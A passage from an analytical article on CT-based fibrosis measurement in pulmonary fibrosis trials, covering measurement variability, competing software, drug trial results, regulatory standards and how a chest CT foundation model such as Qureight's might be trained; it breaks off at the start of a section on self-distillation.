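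How deeply a patient breathes in also affects the fibrosis measurement when software reports it as a share of lung volume. A patient with 0.6 litres of scar in a 4-litre lung has 15% fibrosis. If a shallower breath at the next scan makes the lung volume 9% smaller and the stiff scar keeps its size, the share rises to 16.5%. That looks like a 10% increase in fibrosis, though the amount of scar is the same. Measuring scar in litres, as Qureight's forerunner did, avoids most of this problem. The Belgian company Fluidda addresses the variation in breathing itself by having patients breathe through a handheld spirometer during the scan.

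Scanner settings can cause larger errors. After a scan, the computer builds the slices with a mathematical filter called a kernel. A sharp kernel brings out fine lines but adds grainy noise that can look like reticulation. Lee, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement Variability of Same-Day CT Quantification of Interstitial Lung Disease*, scanned 65 patients twice within minutes. With the same settings, 95% of the differences in fibrosis fell between −0.9 and 1.0 percentage points of the lung, or −15% to 16% in relative terms. With different reconstruction settings, the relative range was −123% to 18%, so one reading could be more than double the other in a patient whose lungs had not changed.

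In routine care, CT settings often change between scans. *Evaluation of e-Lung automated quantitative computed tomography biomarkers in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (George, Rennison-Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that at least one setting differed between the first and second scans in 47 of 107 patients. A trial's scanning protocol should prevent most of these changes.

Slice thickness matters because each voxel averages everything inside it, so a scar line 1 mm wide that stands out in a 1 mm slice fades in a 5 mm one. Thillai and colleagues accepted slices from 0.5 to 5 mm and found that neither thickness nor kernel affected the Dice score. They present this as an advantage over stricter software, and it does let Qureight use scans from more hospitals, but it does not show that volumes from different scans are comparable. If a thick slice blurs away some scar, the radiologist and the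 software will both miss it and still agree. The right test is to measure the same patient with thin and thick slices. *Effect of slice thickness on quantitative analysis of interstitial lung disease* (Pušeljić, Mohorko and colleagues, 2025) described the question as underexplored for software that relies on brightness thresholds.

A trial compares group averages, which have much less random error than single measurements. The same-day results of Lee and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 8% between repeat measurements. In a group of 108 patients, as in PROPEL-IPF, the error in the average would be under 1%. Fibrosis would grow by about 6.6% over PROPEL-IPF's 26 weeks at the PROFILE rate. Lee and colleagues used different software from Qureight's, so Fibr8's error could be larger or smaller.

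Real patients vary far more than this. The confidence interval for yearly growth in fibrosis volume in PROFILE, from 3.6% to 22.9%, implies a standard deviation between patients of very roughly 57%, more than four times the average growth. For FVC in the placebo group of ELEVATE-IPF, the standard deviation was only about twice the average decline. On these figures, fibrosis volume is a noisier measure of progression than FVC, so it would not let a trial recruit fewer patients. The comparison is unfair to the scans, because they came from routine care on many machines, while the breathing tests came from a controlled trial. But it shows that much of the promised precision has to come from good scanning rather than the software.

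### How rival methods differ

The oldest computer methods plotted how many voxels had each density, without segmenting the scan, and described the shape of the curve, which scarring flattens and shifts. The shape predicted survival but could not distinguish between patterns of disease. Current methods can, though they count different things.

| Method | What it measures | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|
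| Qureight's forerunner of Fibr8 | Reticulation and honeycombing | Litres |
| QLF | Scarring, with separate scores for honeycombing and haze | Score |
| CALIPER | Several tissue patterns, plus "vessel-related structures" | Share of the lung |
| e-Lung | Reticulation and vessels together, weighted towards the edge of the lung | Share of the outer lung |
| Data-driven texture analysis | Areas of fibrosis | Share of the lung |
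| Functional respiratory imaging | Airways, vessels and lobes, with simulated airflow | Volumes and airway resistance |

Quantitative lung fibrosis (QLF) has the longest record in trials. It classifies small patches of each slice by texture, and a companion score, QILD, adds the patterns together. CALIPER, from the Mayo Clinic, compares the spread of densities around each point with examples that radiologists have labelled. It needs slices under 1 mm and a kernel that is not too sharp, so it rejects scans that Qureight's software would accept. Its most useful result was that vessel-related structures, as a share of lung volume, predicted death better than any of its other measurements or the radiologists' scores. The vague name is sensible because some of these structures may be scar.

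The Oxford company Brainomix designed e-Lung around that ambiguity, so its main score counts vessels and fine scar lines together. A 2D U-Net finds the lungs slice by slice, and the software then counts every branching or line-like structure as dense as a vessel. It gives more weight to structures near the edge of the lung, because scarring there tends to mean a worse outlook. The score is harder to interpret than a volume of scar, since a rise could come from vessels or scarring, but it avoids a distinction that software often gets wrong.

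George and colleagues, several of whom work for Brainomix, tested the score in 344 people with IPF. In the validation group, patients who scored at least 15% on their first scan died or needed a transplant at three times the rate of the others, after adjustment for age and FVC. Among patients with a second scan a year later, a rise of three percentage points in the score was associated with a hazard ratio of 6.3, compared with 2.5 for a 10% fall in FVC.

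Much of the scan's apparent advantage depends on the cut-offs. When George and colleagues used the full range of changes, the e-Lung score and FVC ranked patients by survival equally well. Both had a C-index of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they put both measures in one model with age and the radiologists' opinion, FVC remained significant but the e-Lung score did not. The three-point threshold is purely statistical, set at half the standard deviation of the changes the team observed rather than at the smallest change that patients notice.

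The threshold did less well in other fibrotic lung diseases. *e-Lung computed tomography biomarkers are associated with outcomes* (Abbasi Dezfouli, Devaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard ratio of 5.7 for a three-point rise in the test group but 2.0 in the German validation group, with a C-index of 0.57. The score from a single scan did much better, with C-indices of 0.75 and 0.72. It seems easier to build software that recognises severe disease than software that tracks it reliably, which is what trials mostly need. Even so, e-Lung is ahead of Qureight in one respect, since it has FDA clearance and supplies a co-primary endpoint in a phase 3 trial, according to ConsultantLive.

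Nobody can say with confidence which method is best. Studies that run several programs on the same scans are rare, partly because developers compete and guard their software, as de la Orden Kett Morais and colleagues note in a review. Simon Walsh, a co-author, had just become Qureight's chief scientific officer when the review appeared.

### Vessel volume and the size of the lung

A difference in vessel volume can look much larger in one unit than in another. Rea and colleagues measured the lung vessels of 118 people with newly diagnosed IPF in Naples and Paris. The vessels averaged 322 mL, or 8.3% of lung volume, compared with 236 mL, or 4.4%, in 20 people without lung disease.

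Roughly two-fifths of that near-doubling in the percentage comes from lung shrinkage alone. The patients' lungs were a quarter smaller, at 4.0 L against 5.4 L, and 236 mL of vessels would take up 5.8% of a 4.0 L lung. This probably explains why the share of the lung taken up by vessels tracked the extent of fibrosis closely (a correlation of 0.65), while the absolute vessel volume barely did (0.21).

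More surprisingly, patients in the new study with more vessel volume in millilitres lived longer after adjustment, whereas such patients in PROFILE died sooner. The link in the new study weakened sharply once Rea and colleagues accounted for lung volume, which suggests that a large vessel volume was mostly a sign of large, well-preserved lungs. The percentage did not independently predict death.

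A likely reason for the disagreement is that Rea and colleagues also adjusted for the extent of fibrosis, while Thillai and colleagues did not. If the Frangi filter counted some scar as vessel, the PROFILE patients with the highest measured vessel volumes would include those with the most scar. The study in Naples and Paris was fairly small and had no data on patients' height, so it does not resolve the disagreement. Still, its results make vessel volume hard to interpret without the lung and fibrosis volumes.

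Vessel volumes measured with different programs also aren't directly comparable. Rea and colleagues list earlier studies of IPF with average volumes from 61 to 270 mL, a more than fourfold range that reflects differences in both patients and software. If a trial changed programs halfway through, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the switch for an effect of the drug.

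## Whether scan measurements can show that a drug works

A scan measurement can help a drug company in three ways, and each needs different evidence. Patients with worse values of a prognostic measurement die sooner, so the company can use it to choose patients for a trial. A measurement that responds to treatment worsens more slowly on a drug that works than on placebo. If a measurement is a surrogate endpoint, regulators accept a change in it instead of proof that patients feel, function or survive better. Most of the published evidence is about prognosis. A company that wants a smaller or shorter trial needs a measurement that responds to treatment, and preferably a surrogate.

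### Why predicting death is not enough

The scan score QLF seems to be prognostic. In *Minimum clinically important difference in Quantitative Lung Fibrosis score*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues studied IPF patients from two phase 2 trials of pamrevlumab, an antibody that blocks a protein involved in scarring. Patients whose scarring had spread to at least another 2% of the lung after 24 weeks later died at about four times the rate of the others.

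The size of that effect is uncertain. The team tried several cut-offs after the trials had ended, and the result for the 2% cut-off was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Thirteen patients died before week 24, so the analysis leaves out some of the patients whose disease progressed fastest. Two of the five authors worked for FibroGen, the company developing the drug.

Longer follow-up in another disease is consistent with this. *Early Radiographic Progression of Scleroderma* used QILD, the companion score that also counts haze, in patients from two trials in scleroderma (also called systemic sclerosis). After adjustment, patients whose score rose by at least 2% died at 2.0 times the rate of the others in one trial and 3.9 times in the other, though the smaller figure could be due to chance.

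Prognosis alone is not a reason to prefer scans to FVC, which has equally good evidence as a prognostic measure. *Predictors of mortality in subjects with progressive fibrosing interstitial lung diseases* found that trial patients with IPF who lost more than 10% of their FVC within a year had 3.8 times the risk of death.

It also does not make either measurement a surrogate. Scar volume predicts death partly because scarring kills people and partly because people with more scar tend to be sicker in other ways. A drug that slows scarring can only reduce the deaths that scarring causes, and it may also do harm in ways the scan does not show.

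Some arithmetic shows how hard this is to check. In PROFILE, each extra 0.1 L of scar went with a death rate 17% higher. Suppose that scarring causes the whole of that difference, and that a drug prevents 62 mL of scar, which is what pamrevlumab appeared to do in phase 2. The death rate would fall by 1 − 1.17^(−0.62), or about 9%. The number of deaths a trial with two equal groups needs to detect a hazard ratio HR is roughly

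deaths = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²/(ln HR)²

For a 9% reduction this gives about 3,300 deaths. About 13% of patients died in pamrevlumab's 48-week phase 3 trial, so at that rate the trial would need about 25,000 people. Drug companies want a surrogate because nobody can run a trial that large in a rare disease. But a side effect that raised the death rate by 10% would cancel the benefit, and a trial of ordinary size would probably miss that too.

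Researchers usually validate a surrogate by collecting many randomised trials of different drugs and checking whether, across trials, a drug's effect on the scan predicts its effect on deaths or symptoms. Comparing patients within a trial, as Kim and colleagues did, cannot show this, because the patients whose scarring slowed may simply have had milder disease.

### Nintedanib as a test case

Nintedanib is a good drug for testing whether scans respond to treatment, since it is known to slow the loss of FVC. *Effects of Nintedanib on Quantitative Lung Fibrosis Score in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a trial that randomly assigned 113 patients to nintedanib or placebo, with QLF as the primary endpoint. After six months, the score had risen by 11.4% on the drug and 14.6% on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −9.2 to 15.6 points. FVC fell by 14 mL on the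 drug and 83 mL on placebo. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the difference in FVC was much closer to significance.

The confidence intervals also imply that the change in QLF has a standard deviation between patients of about 30 percentage points, twice the average rise on placebo. For FVC it is about 206 mL, or 2.5 times the average fall. If a drug slowed both by the same proportion, a trial using QLF would need about a third fewer patients than one using FVC. The same calculation for pamrevlumab's main phase 3 trial gives a similar reduction, about 30%. So scan measurements look more precise in controlled trials than they did in PROFILE, but these reductions are far smaller than the three-quarters that halving the scatter would bring.

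The bigger problem in the nintedanib trial was that the drug appeared to prevent 83% of the decline in FVC but only 22% of the rise in QLF. If those estimates were exactly right, a trial would need about 140 patients per group to detect the effect on FVC and more than 1,300 to detect the effect on QLF. Only 87 patients had usable scans, so the estimates are very unlikely to be exactly right, but measuring something closer to the disease, such as scarring, does not necessarily make a drug's effect easier to detect.

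A larger study, INBUILD, is more encouraging. It tested nintedanib in 663 people with worsening lung scarring from causes other than IPF, and 474 of them joined an optional scan study. McCrear (2026), in *Quantitative CT Predicts Progression, Nintedanib Effect in PPF*, reports the results from two programs, e-Lung and the software behind QLF and QILD. At 24 weeks, the total extent of disease was a relative 7% lower on nintedanib than on placebo in one program and 8% lower in the other. After a year, the difference was 7% in both.

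That is fairly strong evidence that a scan can detect the effect of a working drug. Based on the confidence intervals, a new trial would need very roughly 100 to 200 patients per group to detect the 24-week effect, similar to the number needed when measuring FVC. The scans were part of the original trial, but the analysis appeared seven years after the main results. Anand Devaraj and Peter George, who co-wrote the analysis, also led earlier e-Lung studies.

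The reported effect is on total disease extent, which includes both haze and scarring, so some of the benefit could be less haze rather than less scarring. The two programs' results differed most on haze.

Changes in the scan were also only moderately correlated with changes in FVC. The strongest correlation was −0.46, so one accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in the other. The researchers take this to mean that scans add information FVC misses. But random error in both measurements would also weaken the correlation, and the two explanations are hard to separate in this study.

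### Drugs whose early scans looked good

#### Pamrevlumab

Pamrevlumab is the clearest case of good scan results that did not last. Richeldi, Fernandez Perez and colleagues (2020) reported its main phase 2 trial, PRAISE, in *Pamrevlumab, an anti-connective tissue growth factor therapy, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (PRAISE)*. In the trial, 50 patients took the drug and 53 took a placebo, and nobody could take another antifibrotic. Over 48 weeks, the drug cut the decline in FVC by 60% and slowed scarring. *Improved quality of life, reduced quantitative lung fibrosis*, a paper on a different drug, gives the scan figures from PRAISE as 24.5 mL of new scar on pamrevlumab and 86.7 mL on placebo, a 72% reduction.

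The phase 3 trial, ZEPHYRUS-1, enrolled 356 people at 117 sites. *Pamrevlumab for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, by Raghu, Richeldi and colleagues, reports no significant benefit on any measure. Scar volume rose by 251 mL on the drug and 268 mL on placebo, so the increase was 6% smaller on the drug. The confidence interval extends to an increase about 38% smaller, which is consistent with a modest effect but not with the one in PRAISE. Twenty-three patients died in each group.

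FibroGen then stopped a second phase 3 trial early. Scans from 147 of its 372 patients showed almost the same amount of new scar in both groups, 255 mL on the drug and 269 mL on placebo, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *Zephyrus II* (2024).

QLF and FVC both suggested a benefit in phase 2, and neither showed a clear one in phase 3, so the measurement was probably not at fault. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because the phase 3 patients were sicker and could start nintedanib or pirfenidone during the trial. But only 17% did so, in similar proportions in both groups, and the drug did no better in any severity subgroup. The most likely explanation is that the drug does little and that PRAISE was small enough for chance to produce a large apparent benefit.

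In PRAISE, the breathing test (FVC) and the scan measurement (QLF) came from the same 103 people, so chance could affect both. If the drug group happened to include more patients with slowly progressing disease, both measurements would look better. The changes in QLF and FVC had a correlation of −0.45, so if luck alone had moved FVC by two standard errors in the drug's favour, the scan result would on average have moved by 0.9 standard errors, also in the drug's favour. A good scan result in a small trial is therefore partly a repeat of the FVC result, and drug companies should count it as less than a second, independent piece of evidence.

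ZEPHYRUS-1 also shows how much a scan endpoint depends on the statistical plan. Scar volume on placebo rose by 46% of its starting value in 48 weeks, whereas in PROFILE it grew by 13% a year. The difference may be partly because the statisticians gave patients who died the worst values seen in the trial. Similarly, FVC on placebo fell by 108 mL in the raw averages but 330 mL in the main analysis. The paper also lists the QLF result as a secondary outcome in the methods but as exploratory in the results table.

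#### Bexotegrast

Bexotegrast failed in a different way. This pill from Pliant Therapeutics blocks the activation of TGF-β, a signalling protein that drives scarring. Lancaster (2024) describes INTEGRIS-IPF, a phase 2a trial that gave 89 patients one of four doses and 31 a placebo for at least 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and both FVC and QLF were exploratory measures.

The results looked excellent. Healio (2024) reported that by week 12, FVC had fallen by 3.6 mL on the drug, with all doses pooled, and 110.5 mL on placebo. Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Highest Dose Bexotegrast Found to Improve Lung Function in IPF* reported that scarring grew by 0.2% of the lung on the highest dose and 1.46% on placebo. After six months, the growth was under 2% on the drug and over 2% on placebo, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News' *Bexotegrast reverses signs of IPF lung scarring in Phase 2a trial*.

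Pliant then started BEACON-IPF, a trial in about 360 people, and stopped it in March 2025 on the advice of its safety board and an outside panel. RTTNews' *Pliant Therapeutics Discontinues BEACON-IPF Phase 2b Trial For Bexotegrast In IPF Patients* attributes this to an imbalance in harmful events related to IPF, despite early signs of a benefit on FVC. After analysing the full data, Pliant gave up on the drug for IPF. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits.

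The drug was the likely cause in this case. It seems to have had a real effect on FVC while making some patients worse, and a better scan measurement would probably not have revealed that in advance. The small sample also mattered, because the phase 2a trial's safety results were misleading. In that trial, 2.3% of patients on the drug had a harmful event recorded as pulmonary fibrosis, compared with 9.7% (three people) on placebo.

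| Trial | Patients | FVC, drug and placebo | Scar on the scan, drug and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nintedanib, phase 3b | 113 | −14 and −83 mL | +22 and +37 mL |
| Pamrevlumab, PRAISE | 103 | −2.9 and −7.2 points of predicted FVC | +25 and +87 mL |
| Pamrevlumab, ZEPHYRUS-1 | 356 | −260 and −330 mL | +251 and +268 mL |
| Pamrevlumab, ZEPHYRUS-2 | 372, stopped early | −300 and −330 mL | +255 and +269 mL |
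| Bexotegrast, INTEGRIS-IPF | 120 | −4 and −111 mL (all doses) | +0.2% and +1.5% of the lung (top dose) |

#### An autotaxin inhibitor

A third example uses a different scan measurement, Fluidda's functional respiratory imaging. De la Orden Kett Morais and colleagues cite, in favour of scans, a small trial of an autotaxin inhibitor in which this imaging showed a significant effect while FVC showed only a trend. The drug was almost certainly ziritaxestat, which went on to two phase 3 trials with 1,306 patients. Both stopped early, and Raghu and colleagues note that more patients died on the drug than on placebo.

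These three drugs are a biased sample, since they are well known partly because they failed. They do not show that good scan results predict failure. But they make it hard to argue that an early scan result adds much protection against an expensive mistake, one of the possible benefits of AI-based CT that Proch suggests in *New Imaging Approach Could Improve IPF Trial Design*.

### The trials that use Qureight's measurements

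None of the trials that include Qureight's measurements uses them as the primary endpoint. The oldest is PINTA, a phase 2 trial of GLPG1205, a pill from the Belgian company Galapagos. For 26 weeks, 45 people with IPF took the drug and 23 took a placebo. FVC fell by about 42 mL less on the drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PINTA finished in 2020, when Qureight was a very young data company, so Qureight almost certainly analyzed the scans retrospectively.

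Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib, a drug whose target and chemical structure both came from AI software, in a 12-week phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China. The primary endpoint was safety. FVC rose by 98 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 mL in the 17 on placebo. Insilico announced the main results in late 2024, and Qureight's scan analysis followed in 2025. Such a later analysis is best treated as exploratory, because the people choosing which measurements to present may already know which results would favor the drug.

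The newer trials named Qureight before they had results. In Calluna's AURORA trial, the scans can only support the FVC result. Mediar's systemic sclerosis trial of MTX-474 will use all five of Qureight's measurements. If the drug did nothing and the measurements were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The real chance is lower because the measurements overlap, but Mediar should still say in advance which measurement matters most.

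PROPEL-IPF is the most important of these trials for Qureight, because Fibr8 is a secondary endpoint. This was announced in November 2026, ten months after the first patient enrolled. Because the trial is blinded, the timing is not a problem as long as Contineum sets its analysis plan before anyone learns who took the drug.

The nintedanib trial gives a rough idea of what each trial could detect. In that trial, a drug that stopped scarring completely would have changed QLF by about half a standard deviation in six months. The last column of the table assumes that Fibr8 is as noisy as QLF and is based on an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

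| Trial | Patients compared | Primary endpoint | Smallest reduction in scar growth it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINTA | 45 and 23 | FVC | More than 100% |
| Rentosertib phase 2a | 18 and 17 | Safety | More than 100% |
| AURORA | 90 and 60 | FVC | 94% |
| PROPEL-IPF | 108 and 108 | FVC | 77% |

A figure above 100% means the trial could easily miss even a drug that stopped scarring. A positive scan result from PINTA or the rentosertib trial would therefore require either a lot of luck or an actual reduction in scar. PROPEL-IPF does better, and pooling its two doses would lower its figure to about 67%, but that is still a very large effect. If Fibr8 shows no difference in 2028, that will be only weak evidence that the drug doesn't slow scarring. Fibr8 could be more precise than QLF. The most useful thing Qureight could publish before 2028 is Fibr8's scatter in a placebo group.

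### Should fibrosis be the main imaging measure?

In November 2026, Qureight published a Viewpoint, a peer-reviewed opinion article, in the *European Respiratory Journal* proposing fibrosis extent as the principal structural imaging biomarker in antifibrotic trials. Its main argument, according to Pinching, is that a drug designed to slow scarring should be judged by measuring the scar. FVC measures a later effect of scarring, and things other than fibrosis also affect it.

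The Viewpoint proposes using fibrosis extent to complement FVC, not to replace it. The company also accepts that a surrogate would need much more evidence, including trials showing that slowing scar growth predicts how patients feel, function or survive. The article more immediately addresses the competition between imaging measures, such as lung volume, vessel volume and e-Lung's combined score. Qureight has a commercial interest, since it sells Fibr8 and its chief scientific officer, Simon Walsh, speaks for the article. But it also sells lung and vessel measurements, so it is not simply promoting everything it makes.

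The argument from biology is reasonable, since a cough or a weak blow can lower FVC without new scarring. Early trials already use scans to check whether a drug acts on the disease at all. For example, in a phase 2 trial of the drug BMS-986020, patients who lost more FVC also tended to gain more scar, according to *LPA1 antagonist BMS-986020 changes collagen dynamics and exerts antifibrotic effects in vitro*.

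The evidence for choosing fibrosis over other imaging measures is weaker. The best demonstration of a drug effect, in INBUILD, was for total disease extent, while the nintedanib trial that made scarring alone its primary endpoint found no clear difference. The field also lacks a common definition of fibrosis extent. *Toward precision imaging in interstitial lung disease* cites a systematic review of 185 studies of automated scan analysis. Most were retrospective, and their methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results. If each company's software counts scar differently, their "fibrosis extent" measurements are not the same biomarker.

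Ganesh Raghu, who led ZEPHYRUS-1, favors nearly the opposite approach. In 2024, two years before the Viewpoint, he argued for composite endpoints that cover how patients feel, function and survive, as Medicom (2024) reported from a conference. Raghu and colleagues point out that patients now take antifibrotics as standard care, so a slower fall in FVC may not capture everything that matters to them. That objection applies at least as much to scar volume, which patients cannot feel directly. The bexotegrast trial also supports his argument, because it was stopped over harmful events while FVC still looked promising.

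His proposal would require large trials. Deaths and hospital admissions are infrequent over six months, so an early trial that relied on them would miss most useful drugs. Questionnaires are quicker but subjective, and scores on all three used in ZEPHYRUS-1 varied a great deal between patients.

Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) describes the argument that IPF covers several biologically different conditions, which researchers should separate before testing drugs. On this view, endpoints are not the main problem. Scans could help separate the conditions even if they never become a main endpoint.

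Companies designing new trials have mostly stayed with FVC. For example, *Design of a phase II randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-finding trial* describes a trial of the drug BI 1819479 with yearly decline in FVC as the primary endpoint and QLF as an exploratory one. This seems right for now, because FVC has already supported the approval of several drugs, and researchers have not yet shown that scan measurements can do the same with many fewer patients. Making fibrosis extent a planned secondary endpoint, as PROPEL-IPF does, is a sensible compromise because it produces the trial data missing from the case for scan measurements.

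### What the regulators require

A drug company can use a measurement in a trial without a regulator's general approval, and can ask the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to accept it for that one drug. The FDA can also qualify a biomarker, which lets any company use it for the same purpose without proving its value again.

That purpose is called the context of use, and it has to be narrow. An applicant would have to specify how the scan is taken and measured, in which patients, and what decision the measurement will support, so "fibrosis extent in IPF" would not be enough. At the FDA, the developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering the evidence, then the full evidence, and the agency must accept each submission before the developer can move to the next. The EMA offers confidential advice during the process and publishes a draft opinion for comment before adopting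 it.

The evidence required depends on the purpose. Lung scans would probably be easiest to justify for choosing trial patients who are likely to get worse, since this requires only evidence that the scans predict decline. Both agencies have already qualified a similar measure, total kidney volume on scans, for selecting patients with polycystic kidney disease who are likely to decline quickly. A trial of such patients can be smaller because there is more decline for a drug to prevent. In INBUILD, patients on placebo with higher scan scores at the start lost FVC faster.

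The FDA expects much more of a surrogate. For full approval, it expects strong evidence that changing the surrogate changes how patients feel, function or survive. Under accelerated approval, for serious diseases, it can accept a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company usually then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. Given the results for pamrevlumab, bexotegrast and ziritaxestat, it would be difficult to argue that a six-month change in scarring meets even the lower standard.

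In November 2026 fibrosis extent was still only a candidate for FDA qualification, and neither agency appears to have qualified any other CT measurement of the lung. FDA clearance, which e-Lung has, allows hospitals to use the software on patients but does not make the score an accepted endpoint.

European regulators nevertheless approved Respreeza in 2015 for slowing emphysema in people with an inherited protein deficiency, largely because of CT measurements of lung density. The trial of 180 patients showed no clear benefit in breathing tests. Emphysema destroys lung tissue and lowers its density, so the link between the scan and the damage is simpler than in fibrosis. Still, the approval shows that the developer of a drug for a rare disease can succeed with a good argument, even if regulators have not formally qualified the scan measurement.

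#### Fixing the model before the trial

Software that learns from data raises an extra problem because its developer can change it during a trial. If an update made the software find 5% more scar, and the developer used the old version for the first scans and the new one for the last, patients whose scarring hadn't changed would appear to get worse. If the developer could also see who had taken the drug, it could choose the version that gave the best result.

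A 2024 EMA paper on AI in drug development addresses this. In the late trials that decide approval, the company has to freeze and document the model before anyone opens the data used to test the drug, and the model may not keep learning during the trial. The freeze covers the whole process, including how the software resizes each scan and the probability above which it counts a voxel as scar.

Under the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, a company should define the question the model answers, then assess the risk by considering how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong answer would be. A model that flags blurred scans for a person to check needs little testing, but one that supplies the primary endpoint needs extensive testing on patients like those in the trial.

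In 2025 both agencies qualified AIM-NASH, an AI program that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for fatty liver disease. A pathologist still reviews each result. The model is locked, and the EMA said that major changes would require a new qualification.

That condition complicates Qureight's plans for a new generation of models. Qureight could rebuild Fibr8 on its foundation model, but it would have to show that the new version gives the same measurements as the old one, or repeat the supporting studies. For PROPEL-IPF, it would be simplest for Contineum to use one version of Fibr8 throughout. The trial would then test Qureight's existing software, not the model the Series B is funding.

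## How a foundation model of the chest is trained

Qureight has not published the design of its chest model, the number or source of the scans it will train on, the training method or any test results. The best clue to how it will train the model is a job advert from the day after the funding announcement, Qureight's *Senior Machine Learning Scientist* (2026). The person hired will contribute to "self-supervised pre-training of large foundation models for 3D vision" and then specialise models for tasks such as segmentation.

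Self-supervised training takes its task from the scans themselves, so nobody has to label them. For example, a program can hide part of a scan and train a network to fill it in. Qureight did not name its task. It could use one or more of the published tasks that work on chest CT, or invent its own.

In an earlier advert, *Data Engineer* (2026), Qureight asked for someone to build software that can prepare "millions of scans" for the model. That is a target for the software, and Qureight may hold far fewer scans. The largest chest CT collection that researchers have reported using for this kind of training has about 287,000.

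Drug trials alone could not supply millions of scans. A trial the size of PROPEL-IPF, with two scans for each of 324 patients, produces 648, so it would take about 1,500 such trials to reach one million. Hospitals are a more realistic source. McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues expect Britain's lung cancer screening programme to produce nearly a million scans a year by 2030 (*A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, 2025). Qureight already works with hospitals and research institutions, and in September 2026 it was recruiting a project manager for data partnerships.

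### From a scan to patches

Scans from different hospitals have different voxel sizes. One may have a slice every millimetre and another every 5 mm, so the same patch of scar can span ten slices or two. Many developers therefore resample the scans, estimating the brightness at each point of a new grid with standard spacing. This makes sizes comparable but can remove detail. Increasing the spacing from 0.7 mm to 1.4 mm in every direction leaves an eighth of the voxels, and thin scar lines fade. Resampling a thick-slice scan to a finer grid adds voxels but can't restore detail that the thick slices blurred.

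The next step is to rescale the brightness. Dense bone can measure well over 1,000 Hounsfield units, and developers usually cut off the extremes of the scale. *DALE-CT* (Damron, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the range from −997 to 888. Some models also store the result with only 256 levels of grey, which *TotalFM* (Yamamoto and Kikuchi, 2026) lists among the weaknesses of existing models. Over a range of 2,000 Hounsfield units, each level covers about 8 units, so smaller differences in density disappear.

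A narrower range, or window, shows more contrast in one kind of tissue and hides the others. *CoralBay* (Gatopoulos, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) picks one of eight windows at random for each piece of a scan. Four of them start at −175 or higher, so they turn healthy lung, which is around −850, uniformly black. These windows are reasonable for a model that also has to recognise livers and brains, but Qureight would probably want different ones. Yamamoto and Kikuchi avoid choosing a single window by giving the network three copies of each scan, one windowed for lung, one for soft tissue and one for bone.

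Many recent models are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer for images first cuts the scan into small blocks called patches. For a scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 points and patches of 16 × 16 × 16, the number of patches is

(512/16) × (512/16) × (300/16) = 32 × 32 × 18.75 = 19,200

The network turns the 4,096 brightness values in each patch into a shorter list of numbers, the patch's embedding. In a step called attention, it then compares every patch with every other and uses the comparisons to update the embeddings. Honeycombing at the base of one lung can therefore affect the embedding of an ambiguous patch in the other.

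The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the number of patches. For this scan, each round takes 19,200², or about 369 million, comparisons. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image models, has only 196 patches, so the scan needs nearly 10,000 times as many comparisons. A medium-sized transformer has 12 layers with 12 sets of comparisons each. At two bytes per comparison, storing them all would take about 106 gigabytes for a single scan, more than most AI chips can hold. Newer software avoids storing all the comparisons but still has to compute them.

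Larger patches would require less computation, but these are already coarse. If the points are 0.7 mm apart and the slices 1 mm apart, each patch measures about 11 × 11 × 16 mm, and a scar line 1 mm wide fills only a small part of it. Halving the patch size in each direction would give eight times as many patches and 64 times as many comparisons.

Developers save computing power in different ways. According to Yamamoto and Kikuchi, the model Merlin shrinks each scan to 224 × 224 × 160 points and can train on 18 scans at once per chip, while CT-CLIP keeps 480 × 480 × 240 points and can train on only two. Their own model, TotalFM, processes one organ at a time. CoralBay cuts each scan into cubes 96 points wide and mostly compares patches that are close together.

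### Filling in hidden patches

The masked autoencoder is the simplest of the training methods. McConnell and colleagues used it for TANGERINE, an open-source model for lung screening scans. A program hides most of the patches, and an encoder turns the visible ones into embeddings. A decoder then predicts the brightness of the hidden voxels from those embeddings. The usual loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the mean squared error:

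L = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here n is the number of hidden voxels, xᵢ is the real brightness of voxel i and x̂ᵢ is the prediction. After training, the developer normally discards the decoder and keeps the encoder.

Hiding most of the scan keeps the network from just copying neighbouring voxels and saves computing power. Yamamoto and Kikuchi hide 75% of the patches when they train TotalFM this way. At that rate, the encoder would process 4,800 of the example scan's 19,200 patches and make a sixteenth of the comparisons it would make with every patch visible.

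To fill in the gaps, the network has to learn what chests usually look like. McConnell and colleagues show that TANGERINE can rebuild the branching airways, the texture of the lung and its outer edge from a heavily masked scan. But training with squared error tends to produce smooth predictions. If a hidden voxel is equally likely to be a scar line at −300 or healthy lung at −850, the guess with the lowest expected error is the average, −575, which would appear on the scan as haze. A blurry prediction doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the detail, because nothing is hidden when the finished model is used. Still, the task does little to train the encoder to record fine lines that don't help to predict the surrounding tissue.

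McConnell and colleagues trained TANGERINE on more than 98,000 low-dose scans from SUMMIT, a large British screening study, and 27 public collections. When they repeated the training with 40% and 10% of the scans, the results got worse. Training on the mixed 10% sample gave better results for bronchiectasis than training on a similar number of scans from SUMMIT alone, even when the test scans came from SUMMIT. The two versions did about equally well on most collections that were new to both. The variety of scans therefore seems to matter as well as the number, which is encouraging for Qureight if its scans come from many hospitals.

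### Matching a teacher network

In self-distillation, a network called the student learns to match the output of a second network, the teacher, for a different view of the same scan. CoralBay uses a version called DINO, which researchers first developed for photographs. Each round of training has five steps:

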